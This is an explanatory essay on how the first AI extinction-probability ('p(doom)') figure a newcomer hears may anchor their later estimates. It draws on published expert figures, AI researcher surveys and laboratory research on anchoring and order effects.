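# How the first AI doom probability people hear shapes their later estimates

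## What newcomers hear and what anchoring means

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often state their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". This is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began as a dark in-joke on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where the programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first in a 2009 comment. It reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released the model GPT-4 and two of the field's most decorated scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about AI.

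A newcomer, someone with little earlier exposure to arguments about AI catastrophe, may well hear one of these numbers long before the others. It might come from a headline, a podcast or a friend, and the person who first stated it may be at one extreme of expert opinion. Psychologists have studied for half a century how considering a number (an anchor) before making an estimate shifts the estimate towards that number. They call this shift the anchoring effect. Whether it affects people's p(doom) estimates depends partly on what the numbers are, so this section starts with them.

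### The figures in circulation

Public estimates run from almost zero to almost certain.

| Who | Figure | When | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or higher | by 2025 | existential catastrophe | within 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% | undated | "doom" | none in the usual citation |
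| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (second-hand report) | September 2026 | human extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | autumn 2026 | human extinction | no time limit; if someone builds superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20%, or over 50% | June 2024 | "doom" | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none |
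| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | human extinction | within the next decade |
| AI researchers, survey median | 10% | December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | none |
| AI researchers, survey median | 5% | October 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | none |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | none |

Sources report different figures for Yampolskiy's estimate. Some lists have 99.9%, others 99.999999%, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites 99% and contrasts it with LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. The versions of Yampolskiy's estimate imply very different chances of escaping catastrophe, from one in a hundred at 99% to one in a hundred million at 99.999999%.

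Some of the most pessimistic people give no percentage. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, calls the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Listeners have to choose a number themselves, and anything from 40% to near-certainty would fit.

Hinton's entry has two figures because he gave two in the same answer. He puts the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning, but lowers it to 10–20% to account for the views of people who are less worried. So a newcomer who hears "Hinton says 10 to 20%" gets an estimate that already includes other people's opinions.

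In September 2026 the middling figures became front-page news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, backed him and wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shows how coverage can lose the details of an estimate. Its headline omits both "greater than" and the time limit. The summary above the article includes a time limit, but gives it as "this decade", which would end around 2030 instead of 2036, and it credits the estimate to multiple Anthropic researchers.

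Selection also affects who states a number in public. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he himself considers absurdly high. Palisade concedes that it recruited through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented.

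A newcomer might also ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of AI researchers.

### Why the figures do not share a scale

AI doom probabilities refer to different outcomes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. They reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover its potential: extinction, permanent disempowerment, or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This is one of the better-known forecasting questions, but under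 Grey and Segerie's definitions it is not about existential risk.

Both "extinction or permanent disempowerment" and the death of at least 10% of people include extinction, so a consistent person can't give extinction a higher probability than either. But permanent disempowerment might kill few people, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the rest in charge, so an estimate for one of these doesn't limit the estimate for the other.

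Even one person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for AI takeover. A newspaper headline used the 50% figure and called it "doom". Christiano's newer statement, quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, gives no number. He refers to a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which doesn't show whether his estimate has risen or fallen.

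Time limits matter about as much. If the risk of extinction were a constant 10% per decade, the chance of surviving ten decades would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of extinction within the century. Hubinger did not claim that the risk stays constant, and it may well not. But an estimate of "over 10%" within ten years is not necessarily more optimistic than one of "about 50%" with no time limit.

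Estimates also differ in the conditions attached to them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts Irving's estimate next to Williams's and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Williams's 70% holds only if governments do not regulate and companies do not coordinate a slowdown, so his overall estimate could be well below 70% if he expects either to happen. Bengio's 20%, from July 2023, is an overall figure. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn those abilities against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives something over 25%, close to his stated 20%. If a reporter had quoted only the second step, readers would have heard "more than 50%" instead.

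### Survey medians and means

Surveys partly avoid this problem because everyone answers about the same outcome. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled published AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the October 2023 round, and the resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covers 2,778 respondents. One question concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with a different audience, reports that 1,321 of the AI Impacts respondents answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A version with a 100-year limit had the same median and a mean of 14.4%.

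In September 2026, AI Impacts published a newer round of its survey, based on answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. Across three wordings of that question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These results include no separate figure for extinction because the question again combined it with disempowerment. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents frontier companies, whose staff now publish less at the conferences it used to find researchers.

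Reading the median's move from 5% to 10% as a doubling of concern overstates the change. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% until just over half of the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

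A newcomer could hear either the mean or the median described as "what AI researchers think", and the two can differ widely. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the total divided by the number of answers, so a few large answers can raise it a lot. If ten people answered 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, which is close to the real 2023 result. If the person who answered 80% changed to 10%, the mean would drop to 9.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

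This lopsidedness is almost unavoidable when probabilities are near zero. With a median of 5%, answers can fall at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it, and the actual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, and since the lower half of the answers averages at most 5%, the upper half must average at least 27%. It is correct to say that "the typical researcher says 5%" or that "researchers on average say 16%", but neither statement shows that a sizeable minority gave far higher numbers.

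Estimates vary even more depending on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A newcomer who learns about the subject from that community will hear a different "typical" number than one who learns about it in a machine learning department.

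### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974, using a question unrelated to AI or danger. Plous's *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter, describes the procedure. Each participant watches a wheel of fortune land on either 10 or 65, with chance deciding which. The researcher first asks whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries is greater or less than that number, then asks for the exact percentage.

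People who had seen 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, while those who had seen 65 gave 45%. Because the groups were random, they should have had similar knowledge of the United Nations. The only systematic difference between them was the number on the wheel, which had nothing to do with Africa. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, though later psychologists have offered other explanations.

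The anchoring index turns such a result into one number. It is the gap between the median estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The index would be 0 if the anchor made no difference, and 1 if the medians differed by as much as the anchors did, as they would if everyone repeated the number on the wheel. An index of 0.36 means that the gap between the medians was a little over a third of the gap between the anchors. The index describes groups, so it doesn't show how far any one person's estimate moved. To find out whether the high or the low anchor had the larger effect, researchers need a third group that sees no anchor.

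If the same index applied to AI, and one group of newcomers first considered 95% and another 5%, their medians would end up about 33 percentage points apart. This is only an illustration, and there are good reasons to doubt that the index carries over. Participants in the 1974 experiment had to compare the wheel's number with the quantity in question before they answered. Someone who scrolls past a headline has made no such comparison, and a number that is merely present (an incidental anchor) may have less effect. The effect could also be stronger, because the wheel was plainly irrelevant, while Yudkowsky and Hinton have spent years on the subject and a newcomer might reasonably treat their numbers as evidence. Anyone can look up the membership of the United Nations, but a newcomer whose first number was wildly off has no similar list to check it against. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist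 at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News article that claims about AI extinction come without any means of proving or disproving them.

### Three open questions

Does the first AI doom figure that a newcomer hears pull the newcomer's own estimate towards it, and how strongly?

If the first estimate still influences newcomers after they learn the others, two people who heard the same ten estimates in different orders would still disagree at the end. Psychologists call this an order effect.

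Can a re-anchoring exercise weaken the pull of the first number a person hears? In this exercise, the person deliberately forms their estimate again from other starting points.

One experiment would settle all three. Researchers would assign newcomers a first p(doom) figure at random, then show them the wider range of opinion, give half of them the exercise, and ask everyone again months later. No known published study has done this. The evidence comes from theory, laboratory work on other quantities, surveys about AI that varied the question, and observation of newcomers who were not randomly assigned a first figure.

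## Why a first number might stick, and when that is a mistake

Suppose a newcomer hears a podcast guest put the chance of AI catastrophe at 95% and argue that nobody knows how to control a machine more capable than its makers. A week later, a friend asks for the newcomer's estimate, and the newcomer says 60%. The argument may have been convincing, or the newcomer might have said 20% if the guest had made the same argument without the number.

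Psychologists have several competing explanations for how a first number could shape later estimates. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) ranks anchoring among the best-established effects in psychology but describes its causes as incompletely understood. The explanations make different predictions about the newcomer.

### How a number could get into an estimate

In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of the field, Chapman and Johnson (2000) divide estimation into three stages: retrieving facts, combining them, and expressing the result on a scale. An anchor could interfere at any stage. It matters which one, because an exercise that changes how people combine facts won't help much if the anchor has already determined which facts come to mind.

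Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. On this account, someone who first hears 95% rejects it as too high, then tries lower figures until one seems believable. If they find anything between 5% and 60% believable, they stop near 60%. If they had started from 1%, they would have moved up and stopped near 5%. George Quattrone and colleagues, who proposed this version in 1981, found larger anchoring effects on questions where people thought a broad range of answers was plausible. Few questions have a broader range of plausible answers than the probability of human extinction, so p(doom) ought to be very easy to anchor.

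But much of the evidence doesn't look like adjustment. If people stopped adjusting too early out of laziness, then paying them for accuracy or warning them about anchors should help, and Chapman and Johnson found that it mostly hadn't. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked one group trivia questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and picked a high anchor that only 15% of that group's answers exceeded. They then asked a second group whether the true value was higher or lower than this anchor, and far more than 15% said higher. The anchor had affected the second group before anyone in it had given an estimate, so there was nothing yet to adjust. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, found the same pattern among 106 students. About 16% of answers should have been more extreme than the anchor, but 27% were. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that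 people move in a single direction away from an anchor.

Selective accessibility, a theory developed by Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, explains these results better. To decide whether the true value is above or below 95%, a person briefly imagines that it is 95%, which brings to mind facts that support that figure. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person gives an estimate. Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, then timed how fast they recognised words. People who had considered 5°C recognised "cold" and "snow" faster, while those who had considered 20°C recognised "hot" and "sun" faster.

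A newcomer who first hears 95% might think of cyberattacks, runaway machines in films and whatever examples the guest gave, while one who first hears 0.01% might think of earlier technology scares that came to nothing. Two people with the same knowledge could then give different estimates because each recalled a different part of it.

*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes an experiment suggesting that knowing more about a topic can strengthen anchoring. All participants estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer over the next ten years, but some first listed things they did that affected their health. The anchor had a stronger effect on those who had made the list. Chapman and Johnson's explanation is that the anchor influences which facts people select, and its effect grows when they have more facts to select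 from. By analogy, a newcomer who has just spent two hours on AI risk could be easier to anchor than one who glanced at a headline, though nobody has tested this with p(doom).

A podcast guest's reasons might anchor a newcomer less than reasons the newcomer thought of alone, unless the newcomer trusts the guest. In another of Mussweiler and Strack's experiments, some participants wrote down the thoughts that an anchoring question prompted, while others read a list that a previous participant had written. The readers showed less anchoring, apparently because they distrusted the list and came up with objections.

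Grau and Bohner also challenge selective accessibility, arguing that people retrieve facts that fit their own answer to the higher-or-lower question rather than facts that fit the anchor. Almost every newcomer would answer "lower" when asked about 95%, and would then think of reasons for a lower figure. In their first study, the students who gave the expected answer (lower than the high anchor, or higher than the low one) showed no anchoring on average, while the others showed a great deal.

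This evidence is weaker than it looks because the students chose their own answers, and those who said "higher than the high anchor" would contradict themselves by then giving a low estimate. About 97% of estimates agreed with the earlier answer, so a large gap among the students who gave unexpected answers was almost guaranteed. The average also combines different results for near and distant anchors. Students who gave the expected answer showed a reversed effect when the anchors were half a standard deviation from the typical answer. When the anchors were a full standard deviation away, these students showed the usual effect, with a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. For most newcomers 95% is a distant anchor, so Grau and Bohner's data are consistent with it affecting their estimates.

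The first number might instead change how people use the scale without changing their beliefs, a theory called scale distortion. After hearing 95%, 30% feels small, so a newcomer who would otherwise have described their worry as 10% might call it 30% without being any more worried. If so, the effect should disappear when the question uses a different scale. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found something like this when they asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. Residents who then estimated the average contribution gave $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one. Those who instead estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100 answered 24% after the low figure and 29% after the high one, too small a difference to count as anchoring.

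But the distortion from any one number should also fade quickly, because each new number on the scale would distort it again. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, participants answered twelve other questions on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. The original anchor still influenced them, while the number they had considered just before estimating had little effect. A newcomer sees many other percentages in a week, in weather forecasts and opinion polls, so scale distortion alone gives little reason to expect the podcast's 95% to keep affecting their estimate.

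The guest's number could also work as a hint. Listeners normally assume that people mention numbers because they are relevant, and participants in an experiment may assume the same of the experimenter. Researchers have tried to rule this out by using numbers that are clearly irrelevant. J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker had people add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and consider whether Attila the Hun was defeated before or after that year. Their estimates of the year he was defeated, which was 451, still followed the phone numbers.

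It is reasonable to take a podcast guest's p(doom) as a hint, because the guest was invited for knowing the subject. If newcomers are taking a hint, the number's pull should depend on who is speaking, and it should vanish if they learn that the guest was misquoted. Selective accessibility predicts that some of the pull would remain, because the frightening examples would still be in mind. In *Source Credibility and Similarity of Self-Generated and Externally-Provided Anchors Predicts Final Responses*, Dowd had people answer two trivia questions before showing them an outside figure. According to the title, the source's credibility helped predict the final answers. But hints can't explain all anchoring, because in two of Chapman and Johnson's 1999 experiments, random anchors influenced even the participants who called them uninformative.

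The attitude-change account, which concerns how long the effect lasts, comes from research on persuasion. That research distinguishes people who think a message through from people who rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's reputation. *Elaboration and consequences of anchored estimates* (Blankenship, Wegener and colleagues, 2008) argues that both routes can lead to the same anchored estimate, and *Elaboration and numerical anchoring* (Wegener, Blankenship and colleagues, 2010) extends the argument to consumers' decisions. Two newcomers might both say 60% today, one after reading a headline and the other after an evening working through the guest's reasoning with 95% in mind. The account predicts that the second person's estimate will last longer and hold up better when somebody argues against it. This difference would not show up in an experiment that asks for estimates a minute after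 the anchor.

### When moving towards a number is reasonable

Chapman and Johnson mostly study numbers that carry no information, because any influence from such a number is clearly a bias. A sincere expert's p(doom) does carry information, because it sums up work that a newcomer hasn't done. A newcomer who moves from 5% to 40% after hearing 95% may be as sensible as a patient who takes a doctor's prognosis seriously.

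How far a newcomer should move toward an expert's number depends on how good the expert's judgement is, how many equally informed people disagree, and how the number reached the newcomer. Extreme figures make better headlines than middling ones, so the first number somebody hears is not a random draw from expert opinion, and a careful listener would give it less weight.

People who follow the field closely also argue over how much to defer to others. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how far to trust the best-known pessimist. It describes an older debate about "fast take-off", the idea that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Proponents published their case before many of the counterarguments had been worked out. When the counterarguments appeared, a number of people became much more sympathetic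 to a slow take-off, even though they had heard the case for a fast one first. This is one writer's recollection, not a measurement.

An order effect is better evidence of a mistake than the size of a shift, because it means that somebody has given part of the same information the wrong weight. Tversky and Kahneman found one when they asked some people to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and others to estimate 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. Every number is relevant and the answer is 40,320 either way, but people who started with the 8 gave higher estimates.

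Under the rules of probability, the first number someone hears should not get extra weight for being first. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor for each new piece of evidence, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that the Bayesian approach does not predict order effects.

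Log-odds make the arithmetic easy to follow. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Suppose a newcomer with no view of their own hears 95% from one source and 5% from another, and judges the two equally informative. Adding the log-odds would count twice any evidence that both sources had used, so the newcomer takes an average:

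log-odds of 95% = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

log-odds of 5% = ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94

equal weights: 0.5 × 2.94 + 0.5 × (−2.94) = 0, which is 50%

With equal weights the answer is 50% in either order. Now suppose that whichever source came first gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3:

95% first: 0.7 × 2.94 + 0.3 × (−2.94) ≈ 1.18, which is about 76%

5% first: 0.7 × (−2.94) + 0.3 × 2.94 ≈ −1.18, which is about 24%

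The two newcomers have heard exactly the same things and are more than 50 percentage points apart. The weights are only illustrative.

Someone who thinks the pessimist is the better judge could reasonably give the pessimist a weight of 0.7 in both orders and arrive at 76% each time. The mistake is to let the weight depend on the order, so detecting anchoring requires comparing two groups who hear the sources in opposite orders, not looking at one person who says 76%.

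Real estimates are less symmetrical than the ones in this example. If LeCun's 0.01% replaces the 5%, equal weights give about 4%, because 0.01% is much further from even odds than 95% is. With a weight of 0.7 on the first source, the newcomer ends at about 33% if the pessimist came first and about 0.4% if LeCun did. A plain average of the two percentages is about 48%. How a newcomer combines extreme estimates can therefore matter as much as the order in which they hear them.

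### When the last number wins instead

An order effect can favour either the first number people hear or the latest one. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when the earliest information has more influence and a recency effect when the latest does, and researchers have found both many times. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* gives a familiar example of primacy, in which people judge someone more kindly if the description starts with good traits and ends with bad ones than the other way round.

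Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to work out which to expect. In their belief-adjustment model, published in its full form in 1992, a person's current belief is the anchor, and each new piece of evidence moves it. How far it moves depends on where it already is. In a simplified version, with belief and strength of evidence both running from 0 to 1:

evidence that raises the belief: new = old + strength × (1 − old)

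evidence that lowers the belief: new = old − strength × old

Suppose a newcomer starts at 20% and hears a pessimist and an optimist, each with a case of strength 0.5. If the pessimist speaks first, the estimate rises to 60% and the optimist then halves it to 30%. If the optimist speaks first, it falls to 10% and the pessimist then raises it to 55%. The last speaker has more influence, and the two final estimates differ by 25 percentage points. In this version, the gap always equals the product of the two strengths (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), wherever the newcomer started.

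The cause is a contrast effect. The same objection lowers a high belief more than a low one because the high belief has further to fall. According to Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, a central hypothesis of the model is that the larger the anchor, the greater the impact of evidence against it. This is almost the opposite of a sticky first number. An optimist's argument of strength 0.5 would lower a newcomer's estimate by 45 points if it had reached 90%, but by only 5 points if it was at 10%.

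If all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect. Two pessimists with cases of strength 0.5 and 0.25 move a newcomer's estimate from 20% to 70%, whichever speaks first. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) summarises the two predictions as strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information.

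Experiments have supported much of this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when the conflicting items were further apart. Training participants did not remove it. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people used a plane's route and identification signal to judge whether it was hostile or commercial. They had many trials with feedback to learn how reliable each clue was, but the order of the clues still affected their judgements, generally as Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted.

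In the model, whether the first number has the most influence depends largely on when people form their estimate. The calculations above assume that they revise it after every item. If they wait until the end of a short, simple series, they anchor on the first item and adjust once for everything else, so the first item counts for more. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) shows this pattern with plain numbers. Participants guessed the average of a series only after seeing all of it, and the early numbers influenced them more than the late ones. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected early items to count for more in long series, because people tire and new items move them less.

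The model does not give a clear prediction about whether the first or the latest number would have more influence on p(doom), because a newcomer could fit either description. Someone who states a new p(doom) after every podcast is working step by step, so the latest guest should influence them most. Someone who hears figures for months before naming one is more like the participants who answered at the end. But Hogarth and Einhorn thought that complex material forces people to work step by step even when nobody asks them for estimates along the way, and an argument about superintelligence is more complex than a list of numbers.

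### Whether a p(doom) is evidence at all

Moving towards an expert's number is learning only if the number is informative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it tells us very little. They say a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but there is no equivalent for AI. That leaves only the third, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

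Their best evidence is that people who tried hard to estimate the risk still disagreed. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) debated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

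Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under a common scoring rule, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

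They also worry that future forecasters might anchor on the tournament's published medians and adjust only slightly. The estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything. They don't test this prediction.

This is a strong argument against basing laws on p(doom), but it is less help to a newcomer who wants to know what to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. Someone forming a private opinion has no such reason to ignore them. If an unexplained number deserves little weight, the newcomer should move only a little towards either LeCun's 0.01% or Yudkowsky's 95%.

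Yudkowsky wishes people would stop exchanging these figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his objections. He argues that the risk depends on what people do about it, so a single number without conditions leaves out the most important part. People with the same number may have completely different ideas of how things will go. The numbers are rough, and forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. Most people have no training in giving calibrated probabilities. In practice, he thinks, a p(doom) works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

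A first number might also stick because it shows membership in a group, as the remark about astrology suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else here, also think that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to a cause. A newcomer who adopts the number of the first group they join may be showing that they belong, rather than anchoring or learning. If so, new arguments would do little to change their estimate, though it might change a lot if they made new friends.

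Others defend the numbers, usually while admitting that people fixate on them. The LessWrong post recommends giving a numerical range instead of words like "probably", which people interpret differently. It also suggests distinguishing the overall risk from the risk posed by building superintelligence soon with present methods. One commenter thinks it would be "crazy" to discuss an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line probability. Another points out that several numbers from the same person can be checked against each other. Similar exchanges appear in *Stop talking about p doom*, where a critic calls the term a shibboleth (a password that identifies members of a group) and suggests just saying that AI is risky. The reply is that every technology is risky, and that it is hard to say more than that without probabilities.

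The defenders are at least right that rough numbers would expose differences that words can hide. Two listeners could both accept Soares's "most likely outcome" while holding very different views. Even Narayanan and Kapoor could show how far apart the tournament's forecasters were only because the forecasters had written down percentages.

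## Laboratory experiments on how strongly a number pulls an estimate

The closest precedent for anchoring people on the chance of an AI catastrophe is a survey about nuclear war. The psychologist Scott Plous gave several versions of it to more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. Earlier experimenters had mostly asked about things few people care about, such as soap operas or, in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the membership of the United Nations. Plous wanted to know whether a number would still pull the estimates of people who had already thought about a subject and cared a great deal about it.

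### Estimates of nuclear war

One group first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was more or less than 1%. A second group answered the same question with 90% in place of 1%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their own best estimate. A third group gave an estimate without seeing a number first.

Plous reports in *Anchoring and Adjustment* that, in every version of the survey, people who had considered a 1% chance of nuclear war gave lower estimates than people who saw no anchor, and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. The wheel-of-fortune experiment had no such comparison group, but here it shows that both the low and high anchors shifted estimates. By analogy, a low first number like LeCun's could lower a newcomer's estimate of AI doom, just as a high one could raise it. Plous gives only the direction of the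 shifts, not the group averages, so an anchoring index for nuclear war can't be calculated from the chapter.

The effect did not vary significantly with how familiar respondents were with nuclear issues or how concerned they were about nuclear war. It also made no significant difference whether he asked for the chance that a war would happen or the chance that it wouldn't.

The result on familiarity is weaker evidence about newcomers than it seems. By 1985 almost every American adult had lived with the threat of nuclear war for years, so Plous was mostly comparing people who knew something about it with people who knew more. A difference between subgroups is also harder to detect than the overall effect, so there could be a small difference even though Plous found no significant one.

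Plous warned that people who argue about risk in public can anchor readers on a number that favours the other side. In 1986, a guest columnist in the *New York Times* attacked plans for missile defence by arguing that even a system that stopped 99% of Soviet warheads might not be good enough. Plous thought the columnist had unwittingly anchored readers on the idea that the system would be 99% effective. By the same reasoning, an article that ridicules a p(doom) of 95% still gets its readers to consider 95%. Plous did not test the column on readers, so this is conjecture.

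### How large the effect is on average

Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measured effects from the whole literature, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. They express the average as Hedges' g, which measures a gap between two groups relative to how widely people's answers vary:

g = (mean after high anchor − mean after low anchor) / standard deviation of the estimates

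The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average answer. The full formula for g includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Schley and Weingarten found a g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of the people who saw the low anchor will give estimates below the average of those who saw the high one. A randomly chosen person who saw the high anchor will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who saw the low one about 72% of the time.

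To convert g into percentage points of p(doom), we would need to know the standard deviation of newcomers' estimates. If it were 15 points, a g of 0.825 would be a gap of about 12 points. If it were 30, the gap would be about 25. Both conversions are rough because real p(doom) estimates cluster near zero and have a long tail. Unlike the anchoring index, g also isn't adjusted for the distance between the two anchors.

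Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which inflates averages of this kind. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) gathered a separate set of raw data from published and unpublished experiments. They found no sign of reporting bias and an average g of about 0.7 in the 41 studies they analysed.

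The results also vary widely between experiments, which is a bigger problem for applying the average to AI. Schley and Weingarten report an I² of 93.73%, meaning that about 94% of the variation in results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average of 0.825 therefore covers many different situations, and the effect in a new one could be much larger or close to zero.

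### What makes the pull weaker or stronger

Incidental anchors, numbers that are present but that nobody has to compare with the answer, are the clearest case of a weak effect. Schley and Weingarten found that they had reduced effects or none. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* rejects Critcher and Gilovich's well-known 2008 claim that such anchors influence estimates. The blog's author later learned that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments.

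A headline that gives a p(doom) falls somewhere between the two kinds of anchor. The reader isn't asked to compare anything, but the number is about the quantity being estimated, unlike most of the numbers in the incidental experiments. Scrolling past the headline probably changes a reader's estimate very little, but a reader whose friend asks "Do you think it's really as high as 95%?" is in almost the same position as Plous's respondents.

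A number also pulls an estimate less when the two measure different things. Strack and Mussweiler found that a number for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width. So hearing a forecast of the year AI will match human abilities should affect a newcomer's p(doom) less than hearing someone else's p(doom).

Schley and Weingarten also link smaller effects to random numbers, payment for accuracy, exercises meant to reduce the bias, and knowing on which side of the anchor the answer lies. But experiments that pay their participants may differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses this problem with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that varied the conditions directly. Payment and knowing the direction made little or no difference. The effect was stronger with more extreme anchors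 and under cognitive load, when people had to do another mental task at the same time. It was weaker when the anchor revealed less about the answer. A newcomer who half-listens to a podcast while driving may therefore be easier to anchor than one who sits down with a book, if they take in the number at all.

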